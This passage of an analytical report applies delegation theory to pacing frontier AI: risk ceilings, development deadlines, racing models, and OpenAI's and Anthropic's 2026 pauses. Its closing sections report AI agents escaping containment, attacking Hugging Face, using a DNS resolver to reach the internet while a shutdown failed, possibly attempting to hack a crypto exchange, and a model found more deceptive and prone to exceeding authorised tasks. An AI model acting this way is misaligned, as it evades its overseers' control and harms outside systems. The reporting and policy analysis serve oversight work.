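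Uncertainty about the delegate's preferences can increase or reduce the delegate's freedom. In one example in the slides, each action has two dimensions, which could be the number of users and the range of tools a system may operate. The delegate's ideal point can lie anywhere in a disk of radius 1, and the principal wants to go only a fraction λ as far in the same direction. If the principal knows the delegate's preferences and all ideal points are equally likely, the best set of actions to allow is a smaller disk of radius λ/(2−λ), which is 0.43 for λ = 0.6 and 0.25 for λ = 0.4. If the principal doesn't know how the delegate would trade one dimension off against the other, the best set is the whole disk for λ = 0.6 and a single point for λ = 0.4.

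Restricting an officer on a disputed decision can also lead them to distort other decisions on which both sides would have agreed. With squared losses and evenly spread states, Alonso and colleagues' condition guarantees that full freedom is best once the agreed decisions outnumber the disputed ones by more than about 12 to 1.

### Whether lotteries survive a catastrophe

In the squared-loss models, the lottery sometimes gives the officer too much freedom, but this causes only moderate losses. A constructed test, not a published result, shows what happens when the losses are larger. It uses the earlier example of a hidden safe limit, where a release of width a brings a benefit of a. If the release crosses the limit, the public loses K but the officer loses only k.

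Minimax regret gives a cap of k, the same as the best cap in that example, without using a distribution. Under this cap the officer never crosses the limit, and the largest regret is 1−k, which occurs when the widest release would have been safe. Under a higher cap the officer gambles in some states, and the largest regret is K−k, which is worse whenever K is above 1. A lower cap only increases what the board gives up when the widest release is safe.

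Now suppose that k is below 1/2, and that the board removes the cap with probability p and otherwise keeps it at k. The largest regret must occur in one of two places:

- If the limit is 1, the officer is never tempted to cross it. The board's regret is (1−p)(1−k), which falls as p rises.
- If the limit is just below 1−k, an officer without a cap gambles. The board's regret is p(K−k) + (1−p)(1−2k), which rises with p.

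The two are equal when p = k/K. The worst-case regret is then (1−k)(1 − k/K), so the lottery lowers it by only the fraction k/K. For k = 0.4:

| K | Chance of removing the cap | Worst-case regret, cap only | Worst-case regret, lottery | Regret if the limit is 0.3, cap only | Regret if the limit is 0.3, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.37 |
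| 100 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.40 |

When K is 100, the board reduces its worst-case regret by 0.0024 but accepts an expected regret of 0.40 with a dangerous system, for which the cap would have given zero regret. Few boards would want that trade, but it is optimal under minimax regret because that rule depends only on the worst state.

The calculation covers only one lottery between two caps. Other lotteries over caps might lower the worst-case regret, but by no more than about 0.6 percent when K = 100. Any chance q of a cap high enough to tempt the officer adds at least q(K−1) to the regret in the state where the officer gambles, so q has to be tiny.

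*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives a general formula that fits this pattern. If two options have largest regrets of M and N when compared with each other, the best lottery between them has a largest regret of MN/(M+N). The lottery halves the largest regret from 10 to 5 when M and N are both 10, but lowers it only from 10 to 9.9 when one is 10 and the other is 1,000. The gain from randomising therefore seems to depend on the losses being moderate, and a board that fears a catastrophe can simply announce a fixed cap.

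### Whether worst-case rules ignore evidence

A common objection to worst-case rules is that they leave no room for learning, and this is a serious problem for maximin. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote reveals how many would do better under a new policy, but not by how much. A planner who follows maximin keeps the status quo whatever the vote, while one who follows minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it is greater than average welfare under the status quo. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, also points out that maximin ignores the results of medical trials, while minimax regret uses them more sensibly.

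This reply only partly defends the delegation rules, because the two criteria coincide when losses are squared. The officer responds to evidence about the particular system, but the default-and-gap rule doesn't change if the board learns that dangerous systems are rare, as long as they remain possible.

The board can use such evidence only by narrowing the set of distributions it considers, as Jia does by fixing the average. With a bias of 0.25, the best lottery has a worst-case loss of 0.059 if the board knows nothing about the distribution and 0.054 if it knows the average state is 0.5.

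The narrowing can be risky. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) describes a seller who knows only that the median buyer would pay 100. A price of 100 guarantees an average revenue of at least 50 per buyer, the best possible guarantee. But if the median is really 99, the seller might sell nothing, because the price is fitted exactly to the assumed median.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a guarantee does not collapse in this way if it covers every distribution, as He and colleagues' does, or every distribution with a given average, as Jia's does. A board that relies on another kind of fact, such as a median, can protect itself by adding all distributions within some distance of the ones it considers possible and then recalculating the best rule.

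Another objection is that minimax regret can be inconsistent. In the table at the start of this section, the board prefers a trial to no release. If the wide release is no longer available, the maximum regret is 5 for a trial and 4 for no release, so the board switches to no release, even though it would not have chosen the wide release anyway. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised the rule for this in 1954. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) connects the problem to the more general result that people who follow a set of reasonable axioms must act as though they assigned probabilities and maximised expected utility.

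Manski replies that consistency of this kind is not valuable in itself, and that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The economist Jörg Stoye has also worked out axioms that lead to minimax regret. But the inconsistency matters in practice if the officer draws up the list of options. An officer who wanted a trial could get one by adding a wide release that the board would never approve. The board should therefore decide which releases it will consider before it asks the officer for a proposal.

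## A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

A regulator who cannot estimate how bad a catastrophe would be can still limit its chance, and in August 2026 a group of forecasters suggested such a rule for American AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four ways in which the government could slow the development of the most advanced systems:

- a temporary **pause** on improving them
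- **minimum shares of computing power**, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes
- a **lag** on the AI that companies use in their own research, such as a ban on models less than nine months old
- a **ceiling on risk**, such as "less than 1% existential risk per month" for each company.

The forecasters think the ceiling would be the best of these rules if the government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay within the ceiling. A limit of 1 percent is very loose by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

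The government also has limited time. The forecasters put the American lead over China at four to eight months. They estimate China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress relies on American models and methods.

The economist Li Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits, the regulator commits to a rule in advance and prepares for the worst case, which here is that safety research achieves little.

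### Hazard, knowledge and probability

In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power, or *compute*, among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. Better AI speeds up the research, so the lab covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months.

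The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Part of it comes from running a model of a given capability, and this part adds up with every month the model is in use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and depends on how far the lab advances rather than how long it takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

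hazard = (hazard from running + hazard from advancing) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in knowledge halves the hazard. Slowing down also means running each dangerous model for longer, so it helps only if the lab learns enough in the extra time. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares that delayed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

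Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of getting through a short interval safely is one minus the hazard in that interval. Multiplying these chances together gives e^(−H) for the whole period, so the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Three companies that each run at 1 percent a month for 18 months give H = 0.54 and a probability of 42 percent. If they take 30 months instead, the probability is 59 percent, even though no company exceeds its limit.

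### Why a late start needs a smaller share

Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does with it. At full speed, the lab spends half of its compute on capability research. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much compute at each stage, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its compute and reach every milestone exactly a year late.

This suggests a policy that Gan calls *learn-then-replay*. For the first year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and its AI does not advance. The lab then repeats the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute, and can keep using the other 87.5 percent for safety research.

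### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

Gan sets the ceiling at a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The next steps give the least time in which any lab could meet it:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe likely within weeks. This is about **57 times** the ceiling.
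2. Reducing it by that factor takes 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least **17.2 months**.
4. Development may take at most **30 months**, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay.

The 17.2 months fit within the 30-month limit, but they assume a particular productivity of safety research, which Gan calls the fitted value. If research is less productive, each halving takes longer. If productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

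The 0.57 minimum is optimistic because it assumes that the lab spends all its compute on safety for 30 months, in which case it never builds the final model. Learn-then-replay needs a productivity of at least 0.69. Most of the difference arises because advancing to the final model at full pace doubles the hazard, which safety work must then halve again. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

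At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75 percent chance at the fitted productivity, and a higher one if research is less productive. Under learn-then-replay, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Over the first two years they lose all the value, because the lab serves nobody until month 30. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent over five years.

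### Judgments in place of measurements

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most here. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of companies and the one-year lead are judgments from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters said they were highly uncertain. Gan says the scenario's numbers "are not estimates".

The fitted productivity is even further removed from evidence. The forecasters guessed that their ceiling would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan models that regime as a year's pause at the start, with compute held constant, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. To judge whether real productivity is above 0.57 of the fitted value, a regulator would have to compare two unknown quantities.

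Other forecasts of the danger are much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. Using a lower figure leaves the 0.57 and the 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If development at full speed carried a 25 percent risk and the regulator kept the original ceiling, the minimum period of safety research under Gan's formula would be about 10.5 months instead of 17.2.

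The results are more sensitive to whether early safety research still works on later systems. If half of the lab's knowledge becomes useless as its AI advances across the whole scale, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so the regulator can no longer use it to promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development in Gan's own scenario.

### What the lab may do below the ceiling

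A ceiling on monthly hazard is a cap in the sense of delegation theory, and the lab has discretion below it. Gan's simulations show how much depends on the way the lab uses that discretion. All these figures assume the fitted productivity and a delay of a year:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with no delay | 75% |
| Ceiling, with the lab slowing down only when it has to | about 65% |
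| Minimum compute shares | about 16% |
| Learn-then-replay, with all spare compute in safety | 2% |

The lab in the second row runs at full speed until it reaches the hazard ceiling in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there for about 17 months. It obeys the same ceiling and deadline as the lab in the last row. Together, those two rules guarantee only that the risk will not exceed 77 percent.

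A regulator could instead limit the total hazard over the whole period. A budget of 0.105, for example, would hold the probability of catastrophe to 10 percent however the lab spread the risk over time. Gan mentions such a budget and notes that it would have the same problem with the deadline.

Minimum compute shares do well in this comparison because they make the lab do safety research early. The forecasters, however, prefer a ceiling because they think extra time is most valuable late in development, when the risk is greatest and better AI can help with safety work.

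Gan tests both views by varying the productivity of safety research. When productivity grows with the lab's compute, a ceiling reduces the risk by 74 points and compute shares reduce it by 71. When productivity is a quarter of the fitted value, compute shares still reduce the risk by 15 points, but a ceiling raises it by more than 20 because the lab has to slow down so much that it spends years at the ceiling.

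### The assessor as delegate

To enforce a ceiling, the government needs someone to estimate the hazard. That assessor becomes a delegate, because the estimate determines how fast the company may proceed with development.

A calculation with Gan's figures shows what a wrong estimate would do. It is an illustration and not one of Gan's results:

| Assessor reports | True hazard allowed, per month | Minimum safety research | Productivity needed | Highest possible risk over 30 months |
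|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true hazard | 0.098 | 14.2 months | 0.47 | 95% |
| The true hazard | 0.049 | 17.2 months | 0.57 | 77% |
| Twice the true hazard | 0.025 | 20.1 months | 0.67 | 52% |

Each halving of the estimate saves the company 2.9 months of safety research using all its compute, so the company has a strong reason to lobby for a lower estimate. An estimate that is too high makes the deadline harder to meet, and the government may respond by removing the ceiling.

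The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors in this way and doubts that anyone can easily build an institution that resists the pressure. It also warns that a government could use assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Because the estimate is a judgment call, nobody could prove that it was biased in either case. Corruption is easier to catch under compute shares, since an auditor can check whether a company used its chips as it said.

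Honest assessors can also let too much risk through. Suppose a company's plans all carry a true hazard of 2 percent a month, and the assessor's estimate is equally likely to be half or double that. Each plan has a 50 percent chance of passing a 1 percent limit. If the company submits five plans, each with an independent error, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will pass. Any plan that passes is twice as dangerous as the rule allows. If the government averages the estimates of four independent assessors, the chance that at least one of the five plans will pass falls to about 28 percent. Averaging helps much less if the assessors rely on the same company documents or methods, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

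Experience corrects such errors slowly. If an assessor puts the hazard at 1 percent a month and it is really 5 percent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is still 55 percent, compared with 89 percent if the assessor is right. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence for either figure. Assessors also have little practice at estimating these risks numerically. The forecasters point out that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report on the leading companies with no numerical estimate of risk.

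One alternative is to use AI as the assessor. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a public or outside agency build several AI evaluators with read-only access to every lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently forecast specific events, such as a biological disaster after a model's release, over periods of one to twelve months. Such forecasts are easier to score than a general estimate of existential risk, at least for events that sometimes happen. But the evaluators would run on frontier models, so they could share the flaws they are supposed to find.

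The earlier results on one-sided harm suggest a compromise in which the government sets minimum compute shares and assessors can demand more caution but never less. The worst a lenient assessor could do would be to leave the minimums unchanged. The government would still need to limit how far an assessor could slow one company, both to meet the deadline and to prevent the abuse that the forecasters fear.

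### The irreversible costs of waiting

So far, a year's delay has mattered mainly because of how a rival might use the time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay itself also causes irreversible losses. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and AI far more capable than humans might be able to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

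In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left, and successful AI would raise this to about 1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The result is a much weaker argument against a short delay than it appears, because delaying for a year is different from never launching. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. On Bostrom's measure, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by roughly a fortieth. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay has to reduce it by a little over 2 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a year's delay raises the chance of survival from 25 percent to at least 92 percent, which would be far more than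 enough to justify it.

Bostrom's more detailed models also often favour a pause of months or a few years, preferably after the advanced system exists and researchers can study it. These models count only people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. Including future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a short delay.

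The economist David Tan (2026) gives another reply in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that the gains people give up by waiting are "recoverable and finite", while global ruin is neither. This is true of most economic gains, but not of the lives lost in the meantime. It may also be untrue of a lost lead, since Tan assumes in his own model that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Waiting too long and moving too soon can both cause irreversible losses, so the case for delay depends on how much risk the extra time removes.

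The forecasters respond to the concern about losing the lead by saying that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. They add that American companies' security is too weak to keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, so racing ahead may just give China better technology.

Bostrom warns that if chips and methods keep improving during a pause, progress may be explosive when the pause ends. Gan's model leaves out this risk by assuming that the hazard from advancing rises only in proportion to speed. Bostrom also warns that a pause might move the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban.

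### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

A company that fears catastrophe might seem to need no regulator, since it would suffer along with everyone else. Tan's model, first written in December 2025, shows why this fear can fail to hold it back. Two rivals are deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI. With probability π the AI is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both lose D. Deployment costs I. If the second mover gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

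- **Leader:** πV − (1−π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1−π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1−π)D, is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels when the rival compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is one-half and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The leader expects −460 and the follower −500, so each rival prefers to lead. If a catastrophe costs a million, both payoffs are far worse, but the leader still expects to lose 40 less than the follower. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as the cost of a catastrophe rises.

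In Tan's model, holding back gives no protection from a rival's mistake. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race. If each rival believes that its own AI is safer, a larger D gives it a stronger reason to deploy first. In the example, a developer who believes its own AI has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance gains an extra 50 from leading, which is enough to make it deploy even if the prize is worth nothing.

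The cancellation depends on what each rival expects the other to do. Tan compares leading with following. If both held back, each would get zero, which is much better than −460, so a company that trusted its rival to wait would take D fully into account. Tan notes that cooperation is stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when players choose before the race begins and the catastrophe is worse than losing the prize. Tan also expects reliable monitoring to ease the race while neither side is close to deployment, though it could trigger a sprint near the end.

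Sharing the prize reduces the reason to go first. In the example, the rivals would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the follower were guaranteed 49.5 percent of the prize. Tan also proposes that the leader post capital worth twice the loss from a catastrophe, but concedes that this is impossible for a global one.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), assumes that each lab adds its own share of the danger, so one lab's restraint reduces the total. The catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out of a lab's decision, but each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and each improves its chance of winning by finishing earlier. Using the same 75 percent scenario, Gan finds that racing labs finish in 18 months, while under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff they would take 69 months and the risk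 would fall to 6 percent.

If the common rule can delay development by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent. This is far above the 8 percent under learn-then-replay because the labs in this model use only 5 percent of their compute for safety research. A year's delay reduces the risk much more when the labs have to use it for safety work.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in late 2026, achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary agreement to keep to the common pace would not last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk if they lead to more safety work, but not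 to slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before from winning it.

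## How OpenAI and Anthropic used the power to stop in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to hold back their most advanced models. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer, halted most work on its strongest models in September, and then dropped a planned release. Anthropic postponed its next big training run.

### OpenAI's summer pause

Two discoveries led to OpenAI's first pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company made one of them on July 20, when it found that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which jobs could restart.

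The second discovery concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said on August 7 it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rulebook for severe risks, requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied this rule even though it only suspected that Astra had reached that level.

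On August 18, OpenAI described its response in a statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

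The statement does not give dates for the two-week pause, but Kahn says it began in late July. If so, OpenAI paused before its formal finding about Astra, and therefore before the framework clearly required it to.

OpenAI also did not name the person or committee that made the decision. Under its April 2025 framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach. In the August statement, the company did not say whether the advisory group asked for the pause or whether the board's committee reviewed it.

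Although OpenAI could end the pause at any time, it could not recover the lost weeks. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring alone would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation into the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes what the company lost by training its models later.

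### The September halt

The new safeguards failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On September 20, an agent training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for about another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under the procedure announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the work, so a breach of this kind should have ended within about 45 minutes.

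OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its argument that the training was safe enough to run) that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The monitors did notice when the model reached the internet, but this was of little use while the run continued.

OpenAI stopped that run and then extended the halt. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the dates of the halt as September 20 to October 1.

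The explanation again attributes the decision to "we". Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, announced publicly that the models remained stopped. The announcement doesn't show whether Carroll could have ordered the halt, or who could have overruled it. The halt took 11 days and was as easy to reverse as the first one. OpenAI later said the halt had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but gave no dollar figure.

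### The release that OpenAI dropped

On September 28, during the halt, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

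Of the four decisions, this one is closest to the release officer's problem. The company called off its planned October release because of test results that outsiders didn't have. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the published framework, other leaders could have rejected a safety recommendation.

Shelving a model is reversible, since the company still has it and could retrain or release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers may have waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost or how much of the work on GPT-6.1 it could reuse.

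### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

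Better protection has to come before training because Anthropic cannot take back a stolen copy of a model, even if it withdraws the model from its customers. By contrast, it can end the delay and start training whenever it likes.

Amodei's paragraph on the delay begins "We recently decided" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026), but it doesn't identify who took part in the decision or who could have overruled them. Neither does the Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic had evidently made the decision before it told the public, because training was originally due to start in November.

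Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This has a real cost, though Anthropic hasn't said how much. Its existing models stayed on sale, and the delay did not cover all research and development (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss.

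### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project instead modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

The gap is not very surprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues while the training run is delayed. Its staff can still find better training methods and use them once pretraining starts, and the company's existing models can still help them. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed that help from AI explained much of the change.

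The forecast is a model's output, not a measurement. It also covers only the time gained, whereas Anthropic said it aimed to use that time for security and alignment. If the extra work prevents the theft of a powerful model, the delay could be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. As in Gan's simulations of a year's delay, the benefit depends heavily on what the company does while it waits.

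### The rules that came with the stops

The companies also adopted rules for later decisions. At OpenAI, a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company had already introduced part of this process for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief describes a compulsory alignment test before more employees could use that model.

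OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually try to break the containment. If someone orders a research job to halt, a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

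The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so if staff spend half an hour deciding whether an alert is genuine, the model keeps running during that time. The automatic stop is therefore the more important change for a breach like the one in September, provided it works this time.

Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei presented this as an experiment. The wait gives staff time to find problems in a model before it influences its successors. In its proposals for slowing the frontier, the AI Futures Project gave the example of a nine-month lag, about 20 times as long.

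### Whether it is easier to stop than to proceed

The earlier examples support wide freedom to hold back and tight limits on going further when going too far is much worse than stopping short. OpenAI's rules for its staff fit this pattern. Teams that receive a high-priority alert must pause the work unless they can prove that the model has done nothing wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and that letting a real breach continue does 99 units more harm than stopping it. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 percent. A rule that lets work continue only after staff have conclusively ruled out a breach comes close to this threshold, and in effect leaves teams free to stop.

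The conditions for resuming were also more demanding than the reasons for stopping:

| Decision | What led the company to stop | What it required before going on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous | Stronger, tested containment and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's September halt | One agent's access to the internet | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the containment |
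| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment results below the company's standard | No known condition; OpenAI released a later model instead |
| Anthropic's delay | A decision to require higher standards, without an incident | Enough progress on safety by January to satisfy the company |

A stricter test for resuming makes sense even if the company's tolerance for risk never changes. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of an open route to the internet at 0.5 percent before September 20. With the costs above, it could reasonably have let training run. After the breach, it learns that its containment is weaker than it thought, and it puts the chance of another gap at 20 percent even after repairing the known one. If a round of testing finds an existing gap 80 percent of the time, one clean round lowers the chance to 4.8 percent, and a second lowers it to just under 1 percent. The company should resume only after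 two clean rounds, and it needs more testing if the two rounds tend to miss the same gaps.

OpenAI's tests were hard enough to expose security flaws. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. But OpenAI published this on October 23, three weeks after it ended the halt, so outsiders could not use it to judge beforehand whether resuming was safe.

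A test that is strict on paper can also be too easy to pass in practice. OpenAI spent its summer pause strengthening its containment and trying to break it. The company itself decided that the August work was good enough for training to resume, but an agent still got out in September.

OpenAI went further on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Less than three weeks earlier, Lehane had promised that OpenAI would slow or stop if continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk". His promise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, while the documentation requirement puts it on whoever wants to continue. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and it was still working on a framework to formalize such practices.

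### The case that executives kept both powers

The rules above restrict OpenAI's staff more than its leaders. An engineer may have to pause a run after 30 minutes, but nothing in the published framework requires the leadership to accept advice to keep it paused. If the same executives can stop and resume a run, the stricter test for resuming is only as strict as they choose to make it. Anthropic's test has the same weakness, because the company itself will decide in January whether the test has been met.

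These executives also have a commercial interest in continuing. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before Amodei's announcement. As in the safe-limit example, a larger potential gain makes the same potential loss count for less. Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but promised to stop if Anthropic ever concluded that it could not build AI safely. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

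OpenAI can also change the safety rules that limit it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began revising its framework as its models approached the framework's highest danger levels. The revision may well make the rules tougher, as OpenAI says it will, but a limit that the delegate can rewrite is not a binding cap. Lehane concedes that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for these risks.

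The decisions are hard to explain as publicity alone, because a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen something less damaging to its business. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause ended, and in September it stopped work on its most capable models while competitors carried on. Anthropic suspended the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, which directly delays sales.

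The costs suggest that the executives took the danger seriously, but they don't suggest that anyone could have stopped executives who didn't. There is no evidence in any of the four cases that a safety team, a board or a regulator forced a halt on executives who wanted to continue. The cases are also a biased sample, because a company has reason to announce a halt but little reason to announce that it considered one and went ahead.

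Outsiders sometimes uncover what a company has not reported. In the week after the September breach, the research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this when Kahn's article appeared. As a more regular check, Amodei's essay proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. Amodei also wants the government to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities, which would give someone other than the executives the power to stop.
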